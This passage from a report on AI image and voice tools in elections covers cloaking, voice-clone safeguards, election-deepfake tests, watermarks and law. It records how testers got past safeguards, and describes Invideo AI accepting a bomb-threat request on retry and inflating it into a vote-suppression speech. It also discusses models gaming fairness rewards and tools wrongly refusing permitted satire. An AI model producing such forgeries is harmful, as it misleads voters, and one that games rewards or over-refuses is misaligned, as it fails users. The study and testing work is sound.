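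They measured whether a model's tone was equally fair to both sides and whether it actually helped with each request. They needed both measures because a model can do well on either one by taking a shortcut. If it hedges every answer, its tone is balanced but it helps nobody. If it agrees with whatever the user wants, it is helpful but slants each answer towards the side the user picked. For prompts about tone, the training therefore multiplied two scores:

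$$\text{reward} = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

A useless answer has a help score of zero and earns nothing, however balanced it is.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. Its balance score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model they tested, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader during training and GPT-5.5 to measure the results, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned what one grader scores highly. The trained model also came closer to valuing the lives of people of different races, religions and political views equally, though the training had not targeted this.

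An image company could use the same design by sending its assistant matched requests about politicians from different parties and rewarding it for making the same decision about both. The same two shortcuts would exist, since the tool could treat candidates equally by refusing everyone or by forging anything. Phan and colleagues worked only with text, so nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to images. It should be fairly easy to compare whether the tool carried out, changed or refused two requests, but harder to compare the pictures, because the tool might draw both candidates and give one a kinder face. Equal treatment also doesn't make a decision right, since a tool could treat both candidates equally by adding fake crowds to their halls.

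### Removing a likeness from the model

Instead of blocking requests for a politician, a developer can try to make the model unable to draw that person. It can leave the politician's photographs out of the training data, but this is difficult for someone who appears in millions of pictures, many without a caption. The alternative, known as concept erasure, changes a model that has already learned the face. One common version trains the new model to treat the politician's name as if it were a general description:

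$$\text{minimise}\ \big\|\, v_{\text{new}}(Z, \text{name}, t) - v_{\text{old}}(Z, \text{“a man”}, t) \,\big\|^2$$

As in the formula for editing models, *v* is the direction in which the model changes the unfinished picture, here called *Z*, at stage *t*. After enough training, a user who types the name gets a picture of a different man.

Erasing a politician's name from a model does little to prevent deceptive edits, because an editing model copies the face from the uploaded photograph and doesn't need to have learned it beforehand. Erasure would therefore leave a gap like the one in Gemini. Grebe and colleagues make the related point that erasure restricts what a model can generate, while consent to editing concerns a particular image. Erasure also blocks honest uses, such as drawing the president in a cartoon.

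One advantage of erasure over a filter is that it stays in the model when people download it. Text checks, face matchers and output checks run on a company's servers, so people who use an open model at home avoid them. They also avoid watermarking, as Grebe and colleagues point out. Only what the developer trained into the model remains, and the user can often undo that by training the model further on a few photographs of the person.

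### Protecting the photograph itself

Because nobody can filter requests on a stranger's computer, some researchers try to protect the photographs instead. Their method, cloaking, makes small changes to a picture before its owner publishes it, so that editing models can't use it properly.

Grebe and colleagues' version, VETO, interferes with attention, the process by which an editing model decides which parts of the original to draw on for each part of the new picture. To redraw Keller's left eye, the model should give most weight to the patch that contains her left eye. VETO adjusts the pixels to maximise the entropy, or spread, of these weights:

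$$H = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch *i* of one picture gives to patch *j* of the other. If the eye takes all its information from one patch, its entropy is zero. If it draws equally on 100 patches, its entropy is about 4.6, and the model is mixing her eye with her sleeve and the curtain. VETO does this in both directions, between the original and the new picture. The owner doesn't need to guess what a future user will ask for.

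The researchers tested VETO on 300 editing tasks, a third of them defamatory and a third violent. Half the tasks changed something within the original scene, and the other half put the person into a new one. On FLUX.2, an open editing model, human judges rated 89 per cent of the new-scene edits successful when the pictures were unprotected and 7 per cent when they were protected. The protection changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. An older method, EditShield, stopped new-scene edits about as well, but it distorted the pictures roughly three times as much by one standard measure.

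VETO was less effective on FIBO-Edit, where it needed larger changes to the pixels. For edits within the original scene, it reduced the success rate from 86 to 13 per cent. It still worked on modified versions of the editors without readjustment. However, the owner needs a copy of the editing model to calculate the protection, and these results don't show that it would work against an unrelated editor or a closed one such as Google's. The researchers used synthetic people in all 300 pictures to avoid defaming anyone, and nobody has tested the method on photographs of politicians.

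Cloaking would protect a private person with a few pictures online much better than a senator. Press photographers, opponents and members of the public have published pictures of the senator, and a forger needs only one uncloaked picture. Cloaking also hinders legitimate edits along with deceptive ones. If the photographer had cloaked the picture of Keller's half-empty hall, it would be harder for her staff to edit a crowd into the empty seats and for a cartoonist to put her on the sinking ship.

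## Voice tools: consent checks, blocked voices and candidates' own clones

Cloned speech has no equivalent of the drawn style that shows a cartoon is invented. The closest substitute is a voice that is audibly an impression, which a tool produces only if its maker designed it to. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people struggled to tell real speech from synthetic speech. Listeners on a phone call also can't see a label, and those who hang up early miss a spoken notice at the end.

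In cloned audio, the false claim is usually in the words themselves. Someone who sees a picture of a full hall has to infer that Keller is popular, but someone who hears her cloned voice promise to close the hospital hears the false claim directly. A voice tool has one advantage over an image tool, which is that it has the script before it generates the audio and can check exactly what the voice will say.

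### The New Hampshire robocall

The robocall that imitated Joe Biden in January 2024 was quick and cheap to make. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's primary opponent Dean Phillips, wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls in the US, later obtained his emails. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows that on a Saturday morning he sent the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, and had two versions of the recording a little over an hour later. The magician made them with software from the voice company ElevenLabs and received $150.

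The next evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out. The voice told people to "save your vote for the November election", implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Kramer had also arranged for the caller ID, the only label a phone call carries, to falsely show the number of a former state Democratic chair who was campaigning for Biden.

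The legal consequences depended mostly on how Kramer delivered the message. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices fall under existing limits on automated calls, and in September it fined him $6 million for the false caller ID. He could have faced the same fine even if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. He admitted organising the calls but told jurors he had wanted to warn people about AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he also argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the state had held in defiance of the national party, was only a straw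 poll.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had more success in a civil case, which requires less proof. None of the voters had believed the call, and all three voted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) still treated them as victims of an unlawful attempt to keep them from voting. Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, so the court took the plaintiffs' account as true. On 21 November 2025 it awarded each voter $7,500. Free Speech For People, which gave the League legal help, says the court also barred him from running more "deceptive and coercive" robocall campaigns to frighten voters. Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC.

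Much of this law would give Keller no help against a forged recording posted online, where there is no caller ID to falsify.

### How voice tools check their users

Suppose a stranger uploads the recording of Keller's speech and asks for the hospital promise in her voice. The weakest safeguard is a statement of consent, usually a box that the user ticks to confirm that the speaker has agreed. It gives the company a reason to close the account of a user who lies, but it doesn't stop that user from making the clone. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a commercial Turkish voice tool that requires only such a statement to make "instant" clones from samples as short as three seconds. They acknowledge that they have no policy on public figures' voices beyond requiring consent.

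Alania-2 requires a live reading for its more accurate clones. The speaker has 15 minutes to read aloud a sentence that the program picks from about three million, and the program checks both the words and whether the voice matches the uploaded recordings. ElevenLabs has a similar check, called Voice CAPTCHA, though the company doesn't specify whether every clone has to pass it. *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video company HeyGen requires verified consent from the person whose voice is being cloned, who can have the voice removed at any time.

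The stranger would fail a live reading because he doesn't sound like Keller. But he could clone her voice with a second tool and play the clone's reading into his microphone. Alania-2 won't generate any sentence it is currently using as a test, so people can't use it to pass its own check. It can't stop the stranger from using another company's tool or an open model on his laptop.

A list of blocked voices doesn't rely on the user's honesty. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) explains that the company compares uploaded samples with its No Go Voices list, which is meant to cover public officials, candidates and celebrities. ElevenLabs expands the list as new elections approach. Such a list could have stopped the Biden clone. It would also block Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, because it identifies the voice regardless of whether the use is parody.

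ElevenLabs also checks for content that breaks its rules and can block some of it before the tool produces any audio. Its examples are child sexual abuse, hate speech, and scams and fraud. False claims about voting would be a sensible addition. The check should cover the final script, because some tools write the script themselves from a short prompt. It still can't establish whether Keller ever made the hospital promise.

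If these checks fail, ElevenLabs can trace a recording to the account that made it. This may deter people who expect to be caught, but voters have usually heard the recording before it is traced. Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. In New Hampshire, the account holder would have been the magician, who hadn't written the script.

### Where to set the threshold

Live readings and blocked lists both depend on speaker matching. The program takes the lists of numbers that a speaker encoder produces for two recordings, *a* and *b*, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

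$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. Two recordings of the same person score lower, because a different microphone, a cold or an excited tone changes the sound. The company therefore picks a threshold and treats any two recordings that score above it as coming from the same speaker.

Alania-2's voice check rejects readings that score below 0.45. In one live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20 and the program rejected it within three seconds. Saygili and colleagues report that the check rejects 0.5 per cent of genuine readings and accepts 0.45 per cent of impostors. These rates come from only 13 speakers and 84 genuine pairs of recordings. A single rejection among 84 would be 1.2 per cent, so the true rate for genuine speakers could easily be higher than 0.5 per cent. In the researchers' tests, instant clones scored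 about 0.65 on average against real recordings of the same people, so a clone would probably pass the voice check if nothing else stopped it.

In a live reading, a higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine speakers. On a blocked list, it lets more politicians' voices through but wrongly blocks fewer ordinary people. Suppose Keller is on the list. A clear recording of her scores 0.75 against the stored sample, a recording from the back of the hall 0.50, and her sister's voice 0.48. A threshold of 0.45 blocks all three, so the sister can't clone her own voice. At 0.55 the sister gets through, but so does a forger using the recording from the back of the hall.

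A forger who uses noisy samples gets a worse clone. When Saygili and colleagues used samples with loud background noise, their model skipped between 29 and 49 per cent of the words.

As with face matching, longer lists produce more false matches. If each comparison had Alania-2's 0.45 per cent chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, a list of 100 politicians would wrongly block 36 per cent of ordinary users, and a list of 1,000 would block 99 per cent. The company could reduce these errors by raising the match threshold, but it would then miss more recordings of the politicians themselves.

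A list of blocked voices doesn't protect a candidate who isn't on it, whatever the matching threshold. Sharma and colleagues point out that celebrities can often count on lawyers and cooperative platforms, while lesser-known people have weaker protection and make easier targets. A live reading protects Keller as well as it protects a president, because the program compares the user's voice with the uploaded sample and doesn't need to know who is speaking in the sample.

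A company could combine consent checks with a blocked-voice list by checking a voice more closely when it matches the list, instead of refusing it automatically. Keller's sister could then prove who she is, as could a comedian whose impression of Keller is close enough to match the list.

### The tests of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six popular voice tools. Its researchers asked each tool for five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, including Donald Trump warning people not to vote because of a bomb threat. The center's report, *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), counted a test as a failure if the clip was convincing and the politician recognisable. The tools failed 193 of 240 tests, or 80 per cent.

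| Tool | Main safeguard | Convincing | Unconvincing | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | None that worked | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | None that worked | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Spoken statement | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | Spoken statement | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | Spoken statement | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | Blocked voices | 14 | 1 | 25 |

Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of the speaker reading a particular statement. The researchers made that recording with another cloning tool, and 99 of the 120 tests on these three tools still gave convincing results. Invideo AI at first rejected the bomb threat for two of the politicians but accepted the identical prompt on a second try. When the researchers gave it one sentence about bomb threats for Biden's voice, it expanded the sentence into a minute-long speech urging people to stay at home.

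Only ElevenLabs blocked any recordings, 25 in all. It recognised the five American and British politicians, who were on its list of blocked voices, and refused every statement in their voices. It didn't block the three European Union politicians, among them Emmanuel Macron, because they weren't on the list.

The 240 tests covered 48 combinations of tool and politician, with five statements for each. The tests were not fully independent, because a tool that had accepted a voice would usually read whatever it was given. The researchers asked only for forbidden recordings, so the tests can't show how often the tools refused permitted ones.

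In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, used existing audio to try to clone the voice of one of its employees, which would not be on any list of blocked voices. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers met this requirement by playing audio from a computer. NBC Miami reported that only Descript had a somewhat effective safeguard, a spoken consent statement that was hard to fake without another cloning service.

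ElevenLabs did best in the first test and was among the weakest in the second. Its list of blocked voices protected Biden, but an unknown employee was protected only by a consent checkbox, and a council candidate would probably have been in the same position. The company's 2026 account describes broader protection but gives no thresholds or error rates, so we can't tell from it how many of the 240 recordings its tool would refuse now.

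### Candidates' own clones

Some politicians have good reasons to clone their own voices. After a brain disease took away much of her ability to speak, Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman from Virginia, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 through a clone built from recordings of her earlier speeches. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison in December 2023 when his party played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. The party had written the speech in his style from notes he sent through his lawyers, and captions labelled the voice as AI-generated.

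The strongest safeguards against forgery would have prevented both Wexton and Khan from using voice clones. Wexton's voice no longer matched her old recordings, and Khan couldn't read a test sentence into a browser from his cell. A complete list of blocked voices would also have included them both. To allow such uses, a company needs an employee who can confirm the request with a congressional office or a lawyer and restrict the clone to one account.

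Khan's case remains difficult even then. Politicians often deliver words that someone else wrote, but they can change a line before they say it. Khan couldn't do that while the speech played, and outsiders couldn't compare the speech with his notes. A company should ask the speaker to approve each script where possible, because agreeing to a clone isn't the same as agreeing to every sentence it speaks.

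Translation is a more ordinary use. If Keller records a message in English, a tool can produce a Spanish version in her voice. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, sent residents automated calls in languages he doesn't speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls didn't mention AI, and Adams said people had stopped him in the street because they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. He had approved the messages, but they still misled some listeners.

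A translated clone may also sound less like the candidate. Saygili and colleagues found that voices cloned from English recordings scored 0.41 for similarity when they spoke Turkish. That score would be too low to count as the same person under Alania-2's own check.

### Is the speaker's consent enough?

Keller can't consent on behalf of a voter who mistakes the clone for her. That mistake matters little if the clone reads a speech she wrote, but it matters more if 20,000 voters get a call that greets them by name and mentions their street, because each of them may think she rang in person. An authorised clone also makes it easier for her to claim that an embarrassing real recording was made with the software.

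US law requires callers to get consent before sending most automated calls to mobile phones, including calls in AI voices. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive this rule for political groups. It argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, and that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

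For realistic clones of politicians, a tool should require disclosure as well as consent. It could begin each recording with a sentence such as "This is Maria Keller's voice, translated by computer", in the listener's language. Experiments with deepfakes suggest that a warning often fails to undo the effect of a false confession. Disclosure is easier for an authorised message, because the message is genuine and listeners only need to know how the campaign made it. A campaign could cut the sentence out, but the tool's company could then withdraw the clone.

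### Removing a stumble or replacing a word

Some speech editors let a user remove a word from the audio by deleting it from the transcript, or type a new word and hear it in the speaker's cloned voice. Keller's 90-second speech has perhaps 225 words, and changing one letter in one of them turns "I will not close the hospital" into "I will now close the hospital."

The tool should transcribe the recording before and after the edit and compare the whole sentences, because a check on the new word alone would not flag "now". This is much easier than comparing two photographs, in which thousands of pixels may change for harmless reasons.

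For edits that Keller has approved, a tool could consider whether she could have achieved the same result by recording another take. If she stumbles over a line or mispronounces a street name while recording an advertisement in a studio, she can read it again, so editing out the mistake misleads nobody. She can't redo her speech in the hall. The tool can take out a cough, but replacing a wrong figure for the hospital's budget would create a record of a correct statement that her audience never heard. Her campaign could put the right figure in a caption instead.

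Pauses and stumbles are sometimes the most important part of a recording. If a reporter asks Keller whether she took money from a property developer and she is silent for six seconds, the silence is part of her answer. If voters are worried about an elderly senator's health, they learn more from slurred words than from the text of the speech. The Associated Press avoids these judgements by banning edits within a soundbite. A general tool can't ban such edits in every podcast and wedding speech, but it could do so when it detects a reporter's question or an audience on a political recording.

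## Cartoon styles, visible labels and hidden marks as alternatives to refusal

If a user asks for a realistic photograph of a poll worker tipping Keller's ballots into a bin, a tool could offer an alternative instead of refusing. It could draw the scene as a cartoon, print "AI-generated" across the photograph, or replace the ballots with ordinary post. It could also make the picture exactly as asked and embed a hidden mark that software can detect. That would please the user most, but the picture would still look real to anyone who didn't check for the mark.

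### When OpenAI returns a cartoon

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that it was stylising pictures that show election interference and pictures that may discourage people from voting. The picture of the poll worker falls into the first group, and one of armed men outside a polling station would probably fall into the second. A columnist could still use either cartoon to illustrate an article about fraud claims, but nobody could pass it off as a photograph.

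OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention candidates' likenesses. A picture of Keller stuffing a ballot box would presumably come back as a cartoon because of the ballot box. A picture of her asleep at a public meeting has nothing to do with voting, so the policy as announced wouldn't cover it. In NewsGuard's October test, OpenAI's new generator conveyed false claims about candidates in 80 per cent of cases, which also suggests the protection for candidates is weak.

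It is also unclear whether the policy applies to edits of real photographs. If a newspaper asked a tool to brighten a genuine picture of a burnt ballot box, turning the picture into a cartoon would remove the evidence the newspaper wanted to show.

Someone could still post the drawing of the poll worker under a false headline, such as "Keller's ballots found in bin". Barari, Lucas and Munger found that text was about as convincing as deepfake video, so turning the picture into a cartoon may not help much if the headline makes the same claim.

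### Do visible labels reduce belief?

People can read a visible label without software, but it is hard to place well. A label in a corner is easy to crop out, and one across Keller's face spoils the picture for honest users too.

Labels lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline carried an AI label, people thought it less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect.

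An "AI-generated" label would therefore reduce trust in a candidate's honest translated message as well as in a forgery. A tool could write a more useful label, because it can often identify what it has changed. Voters would learn much more about Keller's hall from "The crowd in this picture is invented" than from "made with AI". Garrett and Poulsen's finding that humour labels reduced belief in satirical posts also supports specific wording.

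Labels may also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but people rated the unmarked ones as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. Labels on particular pictures may therefore make unlabelled fakes more believable, whereas the general warnings that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested made real footage less believable. AI labels on photographs could work differently from fact-checking warnings on headlines.

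Viewers have more reason to trust an unlabelled picture when more of the fakes carry labels. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 realistic pictures of politicians in a feed are AI-made. If 80 of those have labels, 20 of the 920 unlabelled pictures are AI-made, or 2.2 per cent. If 10 have labels, the figure is 90 out of 990, or 9.1 per cent, which is barely lower than the 10 per cent it would be with no labels.

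### How signed metadata and watermarks work

C2PA is a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. A tool that follows the standard attaches to each file a record of which program made or edited it and when. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as the picture's fingerprint, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes even one pixel, the hash no longer matches.

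The signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it, but the picture could still be misleading. Signatures are most useful for defending real photographs. If the camera had signed the picture of Keller's half-empty hall, the photographer could produce the signed file to answer a claim that AI had emptied the seats.

Signed metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Websites often re-encode uploads to make them smaller, which changes the pixels and usually discards the metadata. Cropping an image in a program that supports C2PA adds a new signed entry to the metadata, but other programs discard the metadata or leave metadata that no longer matches the image.

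SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts the mark in the picture itself. One neural network makes changes too small to see, and another learns to detect them. An older and simpler kind of watermark shows why such marks can survive rough treatment. The tool makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker according to a secret pattern, and the detector measures how well the picture matches that pattern. The strength of the match is roughly

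$$z = \frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is the size of the change to each pixel, *n* is the number of pixels and *σ* is how much the pixels vary anyway. With a change of 1 step out of 255, a million pixels and a variation of 50, *z* is 20. A detector that requires a score of 5 would almost never flag an unmarked picture by chance. Cropping away three-quarters of the picture lowers the score to 10, as does re-encoding that wipes out half the pattern's strength, and the detector still finds the mark. If someone keeps only a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the score falls to 2 and the mark is lost. The detector also has to work out how the patch lines up with the pattern, which the formula ignores.

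| | Cropping | Screenshot | Re-encoding | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon style | Survives | Survives | Survives | Everyone |
| Label in a corner | Often lost | Survives unless left out of the shot | Survives | Everyone |
| C2PA metadata | Lost or broken, unless the program supports C2PA | Lost | Usually lost | People whose app or website displays it |
| SynthID watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually survives | People who use a detector |

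OpenAI now uses both SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata for its images, because the watermark can survive a screenshot and the metadata holds more information. The company is also previewing a public website that checks images for its own SynthID marks and for C2PA records.

In audio, SynthID hides a watermark in the recording, and Google DeepMind designed it to withstand added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. ElevenLabs has recently started adding it to cloned speech and offers a free detector. A voter who hears Keller's clone on the phone would have to record the call and upload it to find the watermark.

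A picture may be fake even if a detector finds no mark in it. The forger may have used an open model that adds no mark, or a company's tool whose marks that detector can't read. In Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), an interview from August, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center complained that OpenAI's tool might not recognise a mark added by Google's Gemini. He wanted detectors that work across companies. Chatbots are no substitute, because they often failed to recognise AI images in the center's tests.

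### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. At first it applied to companies whose generative tools had more than a million monthly users. These companies had to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-made pictures, video and sound, give users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

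California's requirement to offer a visible label lasted less than two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment, SB 1000, removed it with effect from 30 September. The amendment also dropped the user threshold, so small companies now have to embed hidden marks too. The text of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) requires each mark to identify the company, the system, the time and whether the system created or altered the content, and to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Legislators were concerned that if a visible label and a hidden mark contradicted each other, people would lose trust in information about where content came from and in whoever the content shows.

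California voters therefore depend on websites to show them what the hidden marks contain. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for this information and display it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* also bars them from knowingly stripping it from uploads, and the revised version in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* covers downloads too. Platforms include messaging services that let someone reach more than 100 users at once, so the rules could apply to some of the apps where voters share clips privately. From 2028, cameras sold in the state must let users add this kind of information to their photographs. Companies that break the rules face penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Only public officials can sue, so a candidate like Keller could not.

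During the 2026 midterms, companies had to embed marks in California, but platforms didn't yet have to show them to anyone.

### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for toolmakers and professional users. Toolmakers must add a machine-readable mark to AI-made content. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*), and this grace period expired that day (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

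Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose this to viewers by the time they first see it. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that a hidden mark doesn't satisfy this duty, because people shouldn't need special software to learn that a picture is fake. A party's media team would have to label its deepfakes, but a private citizen who posts one on social media would not, even though such posts may reach many voters. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers an optional EU icon for these labels.

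The maker of a deepfake in an evidently satirical work must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's example is an altered image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock that politician's policies. Work that might confuse its audience needs the ordinary label. The lighter rule for satire addresses part of Judge Mendez's objection to California's compulsory label on parody, though makers still have to work out how discreet a label can be and remain clear.

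The Commission doesn't count a picture as a deepfake if it shows a scene that defies nature and can't mislead, such as elephants driving cars. Another of its examples is a cartoon version of a historical image. Stylising a picture may therefore free a tool's user from the labelling duty, but the toolmaker must still embed a hidden mark. A realistic picture of Keller speaking on a sinking ship shows something that could happen, so it would probably count as a deepfake and qualify for the satire rule.

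The guidelines are stricter than a test based on an ordinary viewer, because a picture may count as misleading if it would fool the children or elderly people likely to see it. But professional users don't have to consider whether strangers will repost the picture to a wider audience. An image tool should account for reposting, since its developers know even less than its users about where a picture will go.

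Neither California nor the EU requires toolmakers to mark routine edits such as cropping, colour correction and noise reduction. The EU does require a mark when an edit changes someone's body shape or skin colour, or adds people in a way that changes the picture's meaning, which would cover adding a crowd to Keller's empty seats. Both exempt sharpening, but neither distinguishes ordinary sharpening from AI enhancement that invents detail, like the gibberish newsprint in Mitch McConnell's photograph. The EU also treats obscuring a background as routine, which is one way to hide empty seats, though a regulator could still object that hiding them changes the picture's meaning.

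### What YouTube does after publication

In March 2026 YouTube opened its likeness detection system to a selected group of candidates, officials and journalists. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, a candidate proves her identity with a government document and a video selfie, and YouTube then scans uploads for her face. She can review the matches and request a video's removal through YouTube's privacy complaint process. YouTube doesn't promise to remove the video, and it allows parody and satire.

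The system looks for the person instead of a watermark, so it could find a forgery made with an open model that doesn't add one. But a matching face doesn't show whether a clip is forged, satirical or genuine, so YouTube still has to judge each complaint. When the system opened to politicians, it checked only faces, though YouTube was exploring voices. It would have missed a clone of Keller's voice promising to close the hospital, played over a photograph of the building.

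YouTube declined to say who was taking part but planned to open the system to any candidate or official. Until then, a council candidate may have to find forgeries herself. The video creators who had used the system over the previous year requested relatively few removals, and a YouTube executive said most of the matches were fairly benign. Politicians may request removals more often, since they have more to gain from removing an unflattering joke.

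### Can a hidden mark replace a refusal?

One view is that a tool should make what people ask for and add a hidden mark so that others can check it. Such marks barely affect honest users. In the worked example of an image filter, an accurate filter blocked 21 legitimate edits for every deceptive one. Watermarking the images instead would have allowed all 21, without anyone at the company having to decide whether a joke was acceptable. Marks have also helped to expose altered pictures. Full Fact found a Google watermark in the altered photograph of Sarah Pochin and her campaigners, and Gemini identified the closing image of Jasmine Crockett's advertisement as the work of Google's AI.

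In both of those cases, somebody was already suspicious enough to check. Most voters won't be, so a platform has to do the checking and show them the result. Suppose the mark survives in 90 per cent of copies, platforms read it in 70 per cent of those, they display a label for 70 per cent of the marks they read, and half of viewers notice the label. The share of viewers who learn that the picture is fake is then

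$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 0.22$$

These figures are invented and probably generous, yet nearly four in five viewers would see the fake without knowing it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with warnings suggest that some of those who did know would still be influenced by it.

A mark also doesn't make harmful content acceptable. Under the Commission's guidelines, labelling a deepfake doesn't affect whether it is legal. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people, including politicians, without their explicit consent, even if the images are watermarked. Jarovsky lists fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

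Companies should put hidden marks in everything their tools generate, including cartoons, because the marks help fact-checkers and do little harm. But they shouldn't make a picture they would otherwise change or refuse just because it will carry a mark. A fact-checker who has three weeks can trace a fake photograph of Keller hugging her opponent and publish a correction. But if a forged bulletin on the morning of the vote announces that she has withdrawn, some of her supporters may stay home before anyone finds the mark.

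## How refusal tests are run, and what they show about consistency

A company can write a sensible rule and train an assistant to follow it, yet its tool may still refuse to draw Keller on a sinking ship one day and forge her withdrawal the next. To find out how a tool behaves, outsiders have to send it many requests and count the results. So far they have mostly counted harmful compliance, where a tool carries out a request its rule forbids. They have studied wrongful refusal, where it declines a request the rule permits, much less.

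### What to ask and how to score it

A good test contains equal numbers of retouching, satirical and deceptive requests. Testers might write 30 scenes of each kind and make two versions of every scene, each with a politician from a different main party. That gives 60 requests of each kind, or 180 in total. Before sending any requests, the testers should write down whether the tool ought to carry out, change or refuse each one, so they can't adjust their standards after seeing the results. Requests that careful people disagree about, such as the teacher's clip of Keller's hospital promise, belong in a separate group that doesn't count towards the score.

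Testers should report the two error rates separately, because a single accuracy score depends on the mix of requests. A tool that refused every request about a politician would score 33 per cent on this test, since 60 of the 180 requests are deceptive. On a test with nine deceptive requests for every permitted one, the same tool would score 90 per cent.

Some outcomes are neither compliance nor refusal. The failed likenesses of Zohran Mamdani in the Tow Center's 2025 test, for example, reflected a lack of ability. If a newspaper asks a tool to brighten a photograph and gets a cartoon, the tool hasn't refused, but the newspaper can't use the result. Testers should count such cases separately.

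Whether a picture would mislead people is a matter of judgement, so two graders should decide independently. They should see the picture without the request, because someone who knows that the user asked for a forgery will tend to see one. They should also support different parties, given that party loyalty affected which genuine videos people accepted in Barari, Lucas and Munger's experiment. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

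$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they both call 60 pictures out of 100 deceptive, both call 20 harmless, and split evenly on the other 20. They agree on 80 per cent. But each of them called 70 pictures deceptive, so chance alone would produce agreement on 58 per cent, and kappa is only 0.52. Before trusting such grades, the testers should probably rewrite the grading instructions and add some example pictures.

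### How many runs are enough

Luck has a large effect on small tests. If a tool carries out 8 of 10 deceptive requests, the best estimate of its harmful compliance rate is 80 per cent, but a tool with a true rate of 50 per cent would do at least as badly about one time in 18. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

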